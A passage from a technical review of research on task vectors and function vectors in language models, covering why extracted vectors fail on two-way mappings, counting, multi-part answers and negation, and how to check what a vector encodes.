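Here h(x) is the final hidden state for the bare query and W is a matrix. The method runs the model on 256 unlabeled queries with and without demonstrations, then fits W to the difference between the two hidden states. For Llama 3.1 8B, W contains almost 17 million numbers, while a single vector contains 4,096. The higher share therefore shows that a linear transformation can reproduce more of the effect of demonstrations, not that a better fixed vector exists.

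### Relations between objects in pictures

*Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (Fu, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to models that take images as well as text. Given a picture of six objects and the name of one of them, the model had to name the object above, below, to the left or to the right of it. Four example pictures shown beforehand indicated which relation was meant.

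On pictures made from ten held-out objects, Qwen3-VL 4B was right 21.3% of the time with four demonstrations and 23.3% with a function vector. Naming one of the other five objects at random would give 20%, so the demonstrations barely helped. The function vector matched few-shot accuracy, but there was almost no gain from the demonstrations for it to recover.

Fu and colleagues then trained the vector on 1,000 labeled pictures of other objects while keeping the model's weights fixed. Accuracy on the held-back objects rose to 72.2%. The names of those objects can't have come from the training, so the model must already have been able to recognize and name them. The labeled pictures may still have added information about the relations.

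### Shares by type of task

The studies differ in their prompts, test queries and scoring, so comparisons within one study are more reliable than comparisons between studies. All the vectors in this table are extracted, not trained:

| Task type | Share recovered | Model and vector | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word forms and antonyms | 0.97 | LLaMA 13B, task vector | Hendel and colleagues |
| Factual relations | 0.89 | LLaMA 13B, task vector | Hendel and colleagues |
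| Letters and lists | 0.89 | LLaMA 13B, task vector | Hendel and colleagues |
| Picking the last letter of a list | 0.66 to 1.00 | LLaMA 7B, 13B and 30B, task vector | Hendel and colleagues |
| Translation into English | 0.72 to 0.87 | LLaMA and Pythia, task vector | Hendel and colleagues |
| Translation from English | 0.25 to 0.95 | LLaMA and Pythia, task vector | Hendel and colleagues |
| Six word and fact tasks | 0.55 | GPT-J, function vector | Todd and colleagues |
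| Six word and fact tasks | 0.82 | Llama 2 70B, function vector | Todd and colleagues |
| 34 additional tasks | at most 0.74 | Llama 2 70B, function vector | Todd and colleagues |
| Completing ABA and ABB patterns | at least 0.86 | Gemma 2 2B, function vector | *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* |
| Classification | 0.38 | Llama 3.1 8B, task vector | Kwon and colleagues |
| Classification | 0.17 | Llama 3.1 8B, function vector | Kwon and colleagues |

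## How demonstrations combine into one vector, and why two-way mappings fail

LLaMA 7B can use one task vector to turn lowercase letters into uppercase and another to do the reverse. When ten demonstrations mix the two directions, as in "a → A, B → b, c → C", the model still answers every query correctly. But when it is given a task vector taken from such a prompt in place of the demonstrations, it answers correctly only about half the time. Dong, Jiang and colleagues explain this failure in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* with a theory of how a model combines its demonstrations.

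The linear combination conjecture holds that an injected task vector acts like a single demonstration, which the model forms as a weighted sum of the original demonstrations. For example, a vector from "hot → cold, up → down" would act like one pair whose input mixes "hot" and "up" and whose output mixes "cold" and "down" in the same proportions. No such pair of words exists, but the model can add hidden states in any proportion because they are vectors.

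### One demonstration in a linear transformer

The argument for the conjecture starts from a simplified model, the linear transformer. It has no MLPs, and its attention heads use plain dot products as weights, without the softmax that normally turns them into positive numbers that sum to 1. Its inputs are random vectors x_i instead of words, and each output is y_i = Wx_i, where the matrix W defines the task. The model receives the pairs (x_i, y_i) but not W.

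With the pairs in the prompt, the best single layer of this kind in effect estimates W as

W′ ∝ Σ_i y_i x_iᵀ

and answers a query x with W′x. Each demonstration contributes one term, y_i x_iᵀ. This term is a rank-one matrix, which means that it sends every query to a multiple of the same vector, here y_i. A sum over several demonstrations can have a higher rank and send different queries in different directions.

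Dong and colleagues then put a blank token between each input and output to stand for the arrow. They proved that gradient descent can come to rest at a solution in which the arrow tokens collect weighted sums of the demonstrations, and the small models they trained learned weights with this pattern. The last arrow then holds a combined input and a combined output:

x_tv = Σ_i β_i x_i  and  y_tv = Σ_i β_i y_i

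After injection into a query with no demonstrations, the model has only the pair (x_tv, y_tv), so its estimate becomes W′ ∝ y_tv x_tvᵀ. This estimate has rank one no matter how many demonstrations went into the vector.

Suppose one demonstration maps (1, 0) to (0, 1) and another maps (0, 1) back to (1, 0). With both in the prompt, the estimate is the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), which swaps the two correctly. Adding the demonstrations first, with equal weights, gives the single pair (1, 1) → (1, 1), and the estimate becomes a matrix of ones, which maps (1, 0) to (1, 1), an equal mixture of the query and the correct answer. If the two items were "a" and "A", the output would identify the letter but not its case.

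### Why no rank-one map works both ways

Other weights β_i would give other rank-one matrices, but Dong and colleagues proved that none of them can send x to y and y back to x unless y = x or y = −x. The proof takes only a few lines:

1. Any rank-one matrix has the form W = abᵀ, so Wx = a(bᵀx) is always a multiple of a.
2. Suppose Wx = y and Wy = x, and neither vector is zero. Both are then multiples of a, so y = λx for some number λ.
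3. Applying W to both sides of y = λx gives x = λy = λ²x. Therefore λ² = 1, and y is either x or −x.

Both exceptions are possible, since W = xxᵀ/‖x‖² works when y = x and its negative works when y = −x. Copying a word is a case of y = x. Dong and colleagues treat antonyms as a case of y = −x, assuming that opposite meanings have opposite vectors. If real models share the linear model's limits, a task vector should handle copying and antonyms but fail on other two-way tasks.

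### Two-way tasks on LLaMA 7B

To test this, Dong and colleagues combined ordinary tasks with their reverses. Each query still has only one correct answer, because its own form shows which direction applies. For example, a French word calls for English and an English word calls for French. Each cell gives accuracy with ten demonstrations, followed by accuracy with a task vector:

| Task | First direction | Reverse | Both mixed |
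|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase and uppercase | 1.00 / 0.91 | 1.00 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.55 |
| English and French | 0.83 / 0.84 | 0.82 / 0.70 | 0.54 / 0.35 |
| English and Italian | 0.84 / 0.78 | 0.82 / 0.74 | 0.70 / 0.47 |
| English and Spanish | 0.92 / 0.88 | 0.89 / 0.75 | 0.64 / 0.43 |
| Present and "-ing" form | 0.99 / 0.95 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 0.80 / 0.41 |
| Present and past tense | 0.98 / 0.91 | 0.99 / 0.96 | 0.52 / 0.33 |
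| Present and past participle | 0.82 / 0.82 | 0.94 / 0.65 | 0.55 / 0.33 |
| Singular and plural | 0.88 / 0.78 | 0.94 / 0.89 | 0.76 / 0.51 |
| Copying a letter | | | 1.00 / 0.98 |
| Antonyms | | | 0.83 / 0.73 |

The clearest result comes from the two-way letter-case task. The model can do this task, since it always succeeded when given demonstrations. With the vector instead, it can still find the correct letter, but its choice between uppercase and lowercase is close to random.

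Few-shot accuracy also falls in the other mixed tasks. With demonstrations, the model was almost perfect at changing verbs from present to past or from past to present, but only 52% accurate when the prompt mixed the two. Part of the vector's low accuracy on these tasks therefore comes from the model's difficulty with mixed prompts. But mixing reduces the vector's accuracy proportionally more than few-shot accuracy. Averaged over the first eight rows, the vector's accuracy is 92% of few-shot accuracy when the directions are separate and 61% when they are mixed.

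These numbers are consistent with the vector conveying both mappings but not which one to use. The one-way vectors average 0.845 accuracy. A model that performed each direction this well but applied one at random would average half that, or 0.42, which matches the actual average on the mixed tasks. Individual tasks differ from this prediction by up to 0.14. A vector that always triggered the same direction would produce about the same average, so separate accuracies for lowercase and uppercase queries would be more informative than the combined figure.

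Copying and antonyms behave as the theorem predicts, but this may instead be because one rule covers every query in each task. The model can give the opposite of "happy" or "sad" without working out which side of the mapping the word is on. Antonyms also tend to appear in similar sentences, so their hidden states are probably not exact negatives of each other.

### Comparing a vector with real demonstrations

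Dong and colleagues also published average accuracies by category for LLaMA 13B. The task vectors came from prompts with ten demonstrations, and the last column is the share of the gap recovered relative to four:

| Category | Bare query | Task vector | One demonstration | Four demonstrations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual relations | 6.9% | 68.8% | 69.5% | 84.8% | 0.79 |
| Letters and lists | 15.6% | 86.2% | 73.7% | 88.1% | 0.97 |
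| Translation | 7.0% | 73.5% | 57.8% | 83.3% | 0.87 |
| Word forms and antonyms | 12.4% | 85.2% | 56.2% | 88.9% | 0.95 |
| Two-way tasks | 8.3% | 50.7% | 44.8% | 67.2% | 0.72 |

The share of 0.72 overstates the two-way result, because a vector that conveyed both mappings and left the direction to chance could reach up to 50% accuracy. Measured from 50% instead of 8.3%, the vector closes only 0.04 of the gap. It may contain nothing about when to use each direction, which the share alone would not show.

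The two-way average may also include an easier task, possibly copying, because the published percentages fit an average over nine tasks while the task list has eight. All the vector accuracies are somewhat optimistic, because Dong and colleagues report the accuracy at the best-performing layer instead of choosing the layer on separate queries.

The table also fits poorly with the conjecture. If an injected vector acts like one demonstration, it should work about as well as one real demonstration. It did in the linear transformer, but that comparison used only tasks in which W itself had rank one. In LLaMA 13B, the two were about equal for factual relations, but the vector was better in every other category, by 29 percentage points for word forms and antonyms. In Pythia 12B, the vector was again much better on word forms and antonyms (82.6% against 57.1%), while the two were nearly equal on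 two-way tasks.

A looser version of the conjecture is consistent with this. A single real demonstration often leaves the task unclear, while a weighted sum of ten could preserve what they have in common. But such a sum would contain information that a single demonstration lacks, so a limit derived for one demonstration might not apply to it.

### Injecting several vectors

If one vector acts like one demonstration, several vectors might provide what a single vector lacks. A query without demonstrations has only one arrow, so Dong and colleagues tested this on prompts with demonstrations. A prompt with four demonstrations has five arrows, and they replaced the hidden state at each arrow with a different task vector for the same task.

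On two-way tasks, LLaMA 13B gained a little from the extra vectors:

| Demonstrations in the prompt | No vector | Vector at the last arrow | Vectors at every arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.8% | 60.4% | 61.8% |
| 2 | 56.5% | 62.4% | 64.5% |
| 3 | 62.2% | 66.5% | 68.1% |
| 4 | 67.2% | 70.4% | 72.5% |

Most of the improvement over plain prompting comes from the vector at the last arrow. The other vectors add 1.3 to 2.1 points, except on Pythia 12B, where they add less than one. The improvement also depends on extra data. Each vector comes from another prompt with ten demonstrations, so five vectors can draw on 50 demonstrations.

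In the linear theory, every arrow contributes equally. Dong and colleagues attribute the difference from ordinary language models to the direction of attention. Tokens in their linear model can attend to demonstrations both before and after them, while in an ordinary model only the last arrow can attend to the whole prompt.

### How examples add up in a function vector

Wang and colleagues tested the additive part of this picture directly, using function vectors on Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models. To isolate the contribution of example i in a prompt, they blocked attention so that the last token could draw only on that example and the query, and recorded the resulting vector v_i. They then approximated the prompt's full function vector by a weighted sum:

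v_FV ≈ Σ_i w_i v_i

The weights were the same for a whole batch of prompts, so each weight applies to a position in the prompt, such as the second example, regardless of the words there.

The approximation was close on Gemma 2 2B. Its average cosine similarity to the real function vector was at least 0.925, where 1 means the same direction, and it accounted for at least 87.5% of the variation on average. In a smaller check on two tasks, using prompts with 20 examples, the similarities were between 0.85 and 0.97. Injecting the approximate vectors gave 0.82 to 1.12 times the accuracy of injecting the real ones.

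Much of this close fit arises because examples of the same task contribute similar vectors, each with a smaller component specific to that example. When Wang and colleagues built the sum from the parts of other prompts for the same task, the similarity was still often 0.80–0.85. When they scrambled the directions of the parts, the similarity fell to nearly zero.

The examples do not all count equally, however. In a present-to-past task, "make → made" clearly shows the rule, while "let → let" also fits copying. Wang and colleagues placed clear pairs second and fourth in prompts of five and fitted these weights on Gemma 2 2B:

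| Condition | 1: ambiguous | 2: clear | 3: ambiguous | 4: clear | 5: ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples processed separately | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Examples able to attend to earlier ones | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.50 | −0.01 |

When the model processed the examples separately, the last one had the largest weight despite being ambiguous. Normally, the two clear pairs had the largest weights and the last pair had almost none. In prompts with three clear pairs out of ten, letting examples attend to earlier ones also raised the clear pairs' share of attention from 32% to 61%. Further interventions suggested that this shift in attention was the main reason letting examples interact improved the function vector, while changes in the information taken from each example sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

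### A possible cause without the rank-one limit

Additive vectors could fail on two-way tasks for a simpler reason than the one in the linear theory. In a mixed letter-case prompt, "a → A" clearly indicates uppercase and "B → b" lowercase, so giving clear examples more weight doesn't settle the direction. A sum of their contributions would contain both instructions. When the demonstrations are in the prompt, the model can use the query to select which examples matter, whereas a fixed vector is the same for every query.

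For task vectors, the dummy query may make this worse. If the prompt ends in "d →", the last arrow's hidden state may already encode an uppercase answer. Injecting this state into "F →" would then favor "F" when the correct answer is "f". Accuracy should be high when the dummy and real queries have the same case and low when they don't, which would average about half.

This would be easy to check by scoring the two groups of queries separately. For function vectors, which average over many queries, it would be useful to check whether the two-way vector is close to the average of the two one-way vectors.

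### What carries over to real models

Some direct evidence suggests that language models combine demonstrations as the linear theory describes. Dong and colleagues measured which attention connections most affected the model's prediction. Each output token drew mainly on its own pair, and the last arrow then drew on the outputs of all the demonstrations, just before the layer where injection worked best. Changing later demonstrations also altered the task vector more than changing earlier ones, in a pattern close to the weights the theory predicts.

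The rank-one limit is harder to apply to real models, because it would also rule out most one-way tasks. By step 1 of the proof, a rank-one map sends every query to a multiple of the same vector. It could send both "a" to "A" and "b" to "B" only if the vectors for "A" and "B" lay on the same line. Yet LLaMA 7B converts 91% of lowercase letters correctly with a task vector, so it must be doing more than applying a rank-one map. It probably uses the vector to identify the task and finds the answer with its own weights. The rank-one limit therefore can't by itself explain why two-way tasks fail when one-way tasks succeed.

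Real models also carry the query's hidden state forward from layer to layer, and a small change to the theory shows why that could matter. If x and y have the same length, the matrix

W = I − 2uuᵀ,  where u = (x − y)/‖x − y‖

swaps them exactly. It leaves the query as it is, apart from a rank-one correction. If the lowercase and uppercase forms of every letter had equal length and differed by the same vector, this one matrix would switch the case of the whole alphabet. Nothing shows that language models do this, but the proof doesn't exclude it.

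Wang and colleagues point out another mismatch with linear theories, which usually have attention favor demonstrations whose inputs resemble the query. In their experiments, attention favored demonstrations that made the task clear. They propose a simplified model with flexible nonlinear functions before and after softmax attention. They prove that if the model's best solution beats chance, it attends less to ambiguous examples than to clear ones and uses a vector that identifies the task. The function after attention receives both this vector and the query, so it isn't limited to a rank-one map. Demonstrations can therefore combine into one vector without the limit that Dong and colleagues derive.

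Even the role of the arrow depends on the model. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, trained small nonlinear transformers from scratch on regression problems. Injecting a vector reduced the squared error from about 1.2, the level of random prediction, to about 0.25. Useful vectors formed at the output tokens, but only when no arrow or other token separated inputs from outputs. The researchers suggest that pretrained language models use the arrow because they have learned its meaning, while for a model trained from scratch it is only a placeholder.

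### Vectors that can depend on the query

Since a query's form determines the direction of a two-way task, an obvious remedy is to let the intervention depend on the query. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, derive an exact expression for what demonstrations do to the output of an attention head:

u = w u′ + b

Here u is the head's output with demonstrations in the prompt, and u′ is its output if it ignores them. The number w is the fraction of attention that stays on other tokens, and b is the contribution from the demonstrations. Both w and b can change with the query.

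Xiong and colleagues average w and b over 32 queries and apply the averages to new queries. The averages are fixed, but w multiplies the head's own output, so the effect still varies with the query. With this method, Qwen3 8B reversed lists correctly 60.2% of the time, versus 9.4% with a task vector, 21.1% with a function vector and 67.2% with eight demonstrations.

Query dependence accounts for only part of that improvement. The method also changes the activations at the query and answer tokens. On Qwen3 4B, restricting it to the fixed tokens of the prompt format lowered accuracy on reversed lists from 39.1% to 7.8%.

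These results do not cover two-way mappings such as switching letter case. Yang, Cho and colleagues trained a single vector on labeled examples, and the only two-way task in their main comparison is antonyms, which extracted vectors can already do. Kwon and colleagues tested their per-query vectors on classification and regression. *Adaptive Task Vectors for Large Language Models* (2025) also proposes generating a new vector for each query, but being able to adapt to the query does not show that a method chooses the right direction.

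Training one fixed vector on mixed letter-case pairs would test this directly. If the model then switched the case of letters it had not seen in training, a fixed vector would be enough, and the failure would come from how researchers extract vectors. If only per-query vectors worked, researchers would still need to check that those vectors carried the direction of the switch and not the answer itself.

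## Counting, structured output and open-ended tasks

As with two-way mappings, a model can learn some other tasks from demonstrations but mostly fails at them when a single vector replaces the demonstrations. These tasks include counting the colors in a short list, writing an answer with several different parts, and labeling every item in a sentence or list.

### Counting in a list of three

In two of the 14 simple tasks that Li and colleagues tested on Gemma 3 and Qwen3, the model has to count words of a given type. One task is counting colors, so the correct answer for "snake, gold, indigo" is "two", and the other is counting fruits. Few-shot accuracy improved substantially with more demonstrations, but vectors from 32-shot prompts reached less than half the few-shot accuracy at all three Gemma 3 sizes.

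Even this may overstate how much the vector makes the model count. If one, two and three were equally common answers, a model that always answered "one" would be right a third of the time. With a few-shot accuracy of 80%, that would give an accuracy ratio of 0.42.

Vectors worked better on giving the number of letters in a word ("negotiate" → "9") and the position of the only color in a list ("monkey, oryx, white" → "third"), so the problem with counting doesn't seem to be answering with a number or recognizing colors. Unlike these tasks, counting requires the model to combine information from all three words.

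The timing of the injection may explain why this is hard. After demonstrations, the model can keep track of the colors while it processes the list. Without them, it receives the vector only at the final colon, which is too late to change the hidden states of the earlier words. The hidden state of "gold" probably always encodes that gold is a color, which is enough to find its position. But the model has to compute the total in the few layers above the injection.

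Experiments on a simpler kind of counting fit this explanation. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked models how many identical items a sequence contained. In six open-weight models, Dai and Fan could read the running count from the final token's hidden state. Editing it there didn't change the answer, but shifting it across the positions of the items did in three of the models. These sequences were much longer than three words and the model had to count every item, so the comparison with colors is only an analogy.

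### Answers with several parts

Li and colleagues also tested tasks with longer answers, such as giving the antonyms of three words or reversing a list. In their mixed tasks, each word needs a different rule, so "upper, Greece, artists" should become "lower, Athens, artistes". They injected one task vector at the colon, let the model write the whole answer, and scored each part separately.

On many of these tasks, accuracy fell from one part of the answer to the next, even for queries that the model answered perfectly with eight demonstrations. Accuracy stayed high on some repeated tasks and list operations. It fell most steeply on mixed tasks, where the vector conveyed only the first rule. For example, the model might write "lower" and then fail to give the capital of Greece.

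To find out where the later rules are, Li and colleagues recorded hidden states from eight-shot prompts and injected them at a comma in the new answer. They compared states from the colon before the answer with states from the matching comma. This table gives the accuracy of the part right after the comma, averaged over the mixed tasks:

| Model | State from the colon | State from the matching comma |
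|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.004 | 0.455 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.004 | 0.295 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.003 | 0.413 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.003 | 0.198 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.001 | 0.293 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.004 | 0.248 |

The comma's state recovers the next rule fairly often, while the colon's state almost never does. Neither helps with the parts after that, where accuracy was at most 0.016. The comma states also work less well than ordinary task vectors for the same rules tested separately. Li and colleagues suggest that the full representation of a later rule is split between the colon and the comma.

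These results match the pattern on simple tasks, where usable vectors form almost only at the token just before the answer. There were a few partial exceptions. For example, the hidden state of the colon after "Q", which comes before the query, restored some accuracy when Li and colleagues injected it at the colon before the answer. Hidden states from other tokens also seemed to help the model pick the first word of a list, probably because the answer in that task begins with the same token as the input.

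### Filling in a JSON object

Tikhonov and colleagues found a similar pattern in structured output. They had Llama 3 8B convert short car advertisements into JSON. Each answer had three fields, as in {"color":"red","city":"Sydney","model":"Cullinan"}, and each few-shot prompt contained seven examples.

They compared three conditions on 100 pairs of few-shot prompts and new advertisements. In the first, the model received no vector. In the second, it received an ordinary task vector at the arrow before the answer. In the third, Tikhonov and colleagues replaced the hidden state before each field name and each value with the state from the same place in the last worked example. All injections were at layer 15. These are the average probabilities that the model gave to the correct token:

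| Token to predict | No vector | One vector at the arrow | Separate vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field name "color" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| The car's color | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| Field name "city" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| The car's city | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Field name "model" | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| The car's model | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

The single vector changed almost nothing. The separate vectors raised every probability, but the increases for field names are less informative than those for values. The field names are the same in every example, so a state recorded just before "color" could contain just that word. The values change from car to car, and in one case a state recorded just before "green" made the model write "red" for a red car. That state must have encoded something like "give the color" instead of a particular color.

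The vectors were also specific to their fields. In an example that Tikhonov and colleagues show in full, only the state recorded before the color value made the language model produce the new car's color. States recorded before the city and the model name did not, although they came from the same punctuation.

Separate vectors still fall far short of replacing the demonstrations. The model was apparently given the correct text before each token, so an early mistake couldn't affect later fields. If the six predictions were independent, the chance of getting them all right would be about 12%. Tikhonov and colleagues don't report the probabilities with demonstrations in the prompt, so how much of the gap the vectors recover is unknown.

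### Three thousand everyday tasks

The car test followed a much broader study in which Tikhonov and colleagues tested task vectors on 3,096 tasks. The tasks, such as rewriting a sentence with a hyperbole, came from Alpaca, a collection of written instructions with example answers. A language model selected instructions that allowed at least 30 different inputs and had answers a reader could check. Two models then wrote 30 input-output pairs for each instruction.

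For each test, Tikhonov and colleagues drew eight pairs at random, used seven as demonstrations and kept one as the query. They repeated this ten times per task. Because many tasks have no single right answer, another language model gave each response two scores from 0 to 10, one for correctness and one for format, meaning whether it was the right kind of answer. In a task of separating facts from opinions, calling a fact "Opinion" would score high on format but low on correctness.

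With a task vector, Llama 3 8B consistently scored higher for format than for correctness. In a comparison of all layers on 1,000 of the tasks, average correctness was below 3 out of 10 even at the best layer. Tikhonov and colleagues suggest that the vector may convey the need to choose a category but not what each category means.

However, the grading rules make format marks easier to earn, so higher format marks don't prove that the vector recovers a larger share of format. Measuring that share would require the average marks with and without demonstrations, which the paper doesn't report. Still, the gap between the two marks fits the earlier classification results, where vectors helped much less once scoring was limited to valid labels.

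One success was translating the full sentence "The novel explores the complexities of human relationships in a dystopian future" into French. Without a vector, the model wrote another English sentence about a novel, but with the vector it translated the sentence correctly, except that it called the novel a book. A single injection can therefore be enough for a long answer, perhaps because the model can continue from the French words it has already written.

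One failed task was to sort "Banana, Pen, Shark" by type. The model labeled the banana a fruit, the pen a writing instrument and the shark an animal when given demonstrations, but with the vector it repeated the three words in different orders. With the vector, it also copied a sentence when the task was to label each word's part of speech. Both tasks require a separate decision for every item, as the car data does for every field.

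In still longer texts, a few words can determine whether the answer is good. *Not All Tokens Matter Equally* (2026) discusses this problem in chest X-ray reports, which consist largely of standard phrases. The words that name a disease are rare, so a vector trained to match every token equally well may mostly reproduce the standard phrases. Small errors also accumulate as the model writes.

### Negated sentences

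Yanaka and Yamamoto found that negation tasks can be difficult for reasons other than answer length. They used sentences from online reviews, such as "I do not call customer service often." In one task, the model had to find the negation word, here "not", and in another it had to give the word's scope, the part of the sentence it negates.

The test used only queries that the model answered correctly with ten demonstrations. For finding the negation word, vectors recovered about 90% of the correct answers on GPT-J and 80% on Qwen3 4B. For finding the negation's scope, they recovered between 0% and 50%, depending on the model, the kind of vector and the answer format.

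The model had to copy out the whole scope in one format and put brackets around it in another. In a third, it had to give only the scope's last word ("often" in the example), and vectors did poorly there too. With function vectors, Yanaka and Yamamoto also repeated the injection at every token of a longer answer, so a single injection wearing off can't explain those failures.

The last-word result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models could barely do the task even with demonstrations. GPT-J scored 24.5% and Qwen3 4B 32.6%, while a heuristic baseline scored 56.9%. The models probably answered some of the queries that passed the filter correctly by luck, which no vector could be expected to reproduce. The vectors fail most clearly on Qwen3 4B with the other two formats, where few-shot accuracy was 76.0% for copying the scope and 69.8% for bracketing it.

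### Missing information or a failed injection

These failures have two main explanations. The information needed for the task may be spread over several positions, so no single vector contains all of it. Or the vector may contain the information, but injecting it at one position may not restart the computation that would use it. Tikhonov and colleagues consider a version of the second explanation in which noise obscures the relevant part of the vector.

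The car test favors the first explanation, since vectors from later positions worked and the one from the arrow didn't. But the arrow's state may still contain the later fields in some form. In the test with commas, Li and colleagues went further and moved the colon's state to where the model needs the second rule, but it still didn't help. The colon's state therefore doesn't seem to contain the second rule in a form that works at the comma, although injecting it there may just have made the model apply the first rule again.

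The hidden state at the colon contains some information about the wider task. The vector for antonyms alone differs from the one for antonyms as the first step of a mixed task, even though both produce the same first answer. Some of the difference may come from the other words in the prompt. Li and colleagues trained classifiers to recognize tasks from hidden states that don't work as vectors. The classifiers also recognized the same tasks in states that do work, with 75% accuracy on list operations and 100% on the other tasks.

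*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) provides limited evidence for the second explanation. Nadaf tested 12 tasks on six models and converted the models' intermediate hidden states directly into tokens to see whether the correct answer was already there. Vectors scored 10% or less in only four of the 72 combinations of task and model. In three of these, all on Mistral 7B, the hidden states contained some readable information about the answer. However, the threshold for counting information as readable was low, and the prompts named the task instead of containing only the query.

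The question is still open for counting. Replacing the colon's hidden state could erase something the model needs, but that can't fully explain it, because function vectors leave the existing state in place and also did poorly on the tasks that were hard for task vectors. A better test would also change the hidden states of the listed words, using an average from other lists so that the correct count couldn't leak in. This seems worth trying because the method of Xiong and colleagues, which also changes activations at the query, did much better than a task vector at reversing lists.

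### Multi-step reasoning

Few studies have tested these vectors on problems that require several steps of reasoning. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) studies puzzles that require the model to link a city to another fact through its country, which the prompt doesn't mention. It reports evidence that Gemma 2 27B infers the missing country, but the experiments move activations between few-shot prompts rather than into a query without examples.

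Li Li, Ziyi Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CoT Vectors*, used a method closer to the usual one. They ran a model on problems with and without a written solution before the answer, took the difference between the hidden states at the answer, and averaged it over many problems. They then added this vector at every step while the model solved new problems. The baseline was prompting the model to think step by step.

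Averaged over four sets of mathematics and general-knowledge questions, the vector raised accuracy from 56.4% to 58.8% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and by 1.1 points on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. These small gains come from the layer that worked best. With 1,000 questions in a test set, the standard error of a single accuracy is more than one point. Averaged over all layers, accuracy was below the baseline. The middle layers, which usually work best for simple tasks, did especially badly. *CoT Vectors* attributes this to the hidden states in those layers, which vary too much between problems for an average to be useful.

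Trained vectors can produce much larger gains. Qi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight Reasoning Transfer via Chain-of-Thought Vector Projection*, trained a vector in a large model and then trained a matrix to convert it for a smaller one. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, the converted vector raised the base version of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 38.1% to 59.1%. The instruction-tuned version already scored 76.1% and gained only 0.3 points. The vector may therefore mostly supply a problem-solving method that instruction tuning also teaches.

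Neither study compares its vectors with few-shot prompting, so they don't show what share of the benefit of worked examples a vector can recover.

Qi and colleagues also ran two control experiments. Training a vector directly in the small model gave 37.5%, slightly worse than using no vector. Starting from a random vector and training the matrix gave 42.6%. A matrix can turn any nonzero vector into any other, so both controls could in principle have reached the vector that scored 59.1%, but training didn't find it. Failing to find a vector that makes a model count colors would likewise be weak evidence that none exists.

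## Checking that the vector carries the intended task

A vector can raise accuracy on a task without representing that task. It may trigger a simpler task that shares some of the answers, or only make words of the right kind more likely. An accuracy score alone can't distinguish these cases, so an evaluator also has to look at the model's wrong answers and at how other vectors affect answers to the same queries.

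### Vectors that gave the neighboring month

In a study posted on an online forum in August 2026, for example, researchers tried to extract vectors for "move k months forward" from Llama 3.2 3B, with k from 0 to 11. For k = 3, a demonstration might be "May → August", and the correct answer to "October" would be "January". They used Todd and colleagues' method and repeated the extraction with six different sets of months in the demonstrations. Every prompt had the same number of demonstrations, so prompts from the smaller sets repeated the same few months.

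All the vectors passed three common tests:

- With demonstrations in the prompt, the model could do the task. Its accuracy on the hardest shift was between 0.38 and 0.83, depending on the set, compared with 0.08 on the bare query.
- Vectors extracted from separate halves of the prompts were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.98.
- Injecting the vectors tripled accuracy on bare queries from 0.08 to 0.26, even for the set that later turned out worst.

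The researchers then read the answers. Vectors from the smaller sets mostly made the model name the month just before or after the query, whatever k was. With a vector for k = 6, the query "March" would tend to produce "February" or "April" instead of "September".

The margin measures this by subtracting the share of neighboring months from the share of correct answers. It excludes k = 0, 1 and 11, where a neighboring month is correct or nearly correct. A margin of +1 means the model always moves k months, and −1 means it always gives a neighbor.

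| Months in the demonstrations | Distinct months per prompt | Few-shot accuracy, hardest shift | Margin with the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 8.6 | 0.38 | +0.35 |
| 9 months | 7.1 | 0.44 | +0.34 |
| January to June | 4.9 | 0.83 | −0.31 |
| July to December | 4.9 | 0.81 | −0.46 |
| January to April | 3.0 | 0.61 | −0.70 |
| September to December | 3.0 | 0.54 | −0.94 |

Even in the best set, at most 68% of the answers were correct, because the margin was 0.35 and the two shares can't add up to more than 1.

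The September-to-December vectors had a margin of exactly −1 on queries from those same four months, so unfamiliar months can't explain the failure. None of the 672 combinations of layer and strength tested on the failing vectors gave a positive margin.

### Why the three tests missed it

The correct answer is the query month or one next to it only when the shift k is 0, 1 or 11 months. On the bare query, the model repeats the month it was given, which is correct only for k = 0, so the baseline accuracy is 1/12, or 0.08. If the vectors for k = 0, 1 and 11 always worked and the other nine never did, the average would be 3/12, or 0.25. The reported average is 0.26, so the whole improvement could come from the two shifts where a neighboring month is correct. Reporting accuracy separately for each shift would have shown whether it did.

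Few-shot accuracy measures the model with demonstrations in its prompt, so it can't show what a vector contains. Agreement between two extractions is also weak evidence, since both can contain the same wrong task. Agreement was slightly higher for the smaller sets of months (0.991 to 0.993) than for all 12 (0.980), probably because their prompts varied less. The twelve vectors also shared 80–95% of their content, so two extractions could agree mainly because of the part that doesn't depend on k.

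The researchers suggest that each prompt, with only three distinct months, may not contain enough information to identify the task, so the model falls back on a familiar one. But when the model had the demonstrations, it still moved by the right number of months, including for months that the demonstrations didn't contain. It must have worked out the size of the shift in some way that the vector doesn't capture.

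The cause is also less certain than it appears from the table. The smaller sets had fewer months overall as well as fewer per prompt, and the four that failed were all runs of consecutive months. Drawing three scattered months from the full year for each prompt would separate these explanations. The study covers one model and one family of tasks, and it provides little evidence about Hendel and colleagues' task vectors, whose margins were negative for every set, including the full year.

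### Does the vector only boost answer words?

When converted into words, Todd and colleagues' vectors for sports, film reviews and several other tasks gave likely answers. The vector for capitals gave "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris", and the one for plurals gave "cards" and "stocks". The antonym vector gave words about reversal, such as "counterpart" and "negate", while the French vector gave nonsense. A function vector may therefore only raise the probability of likely answers, leaving the model to select one.

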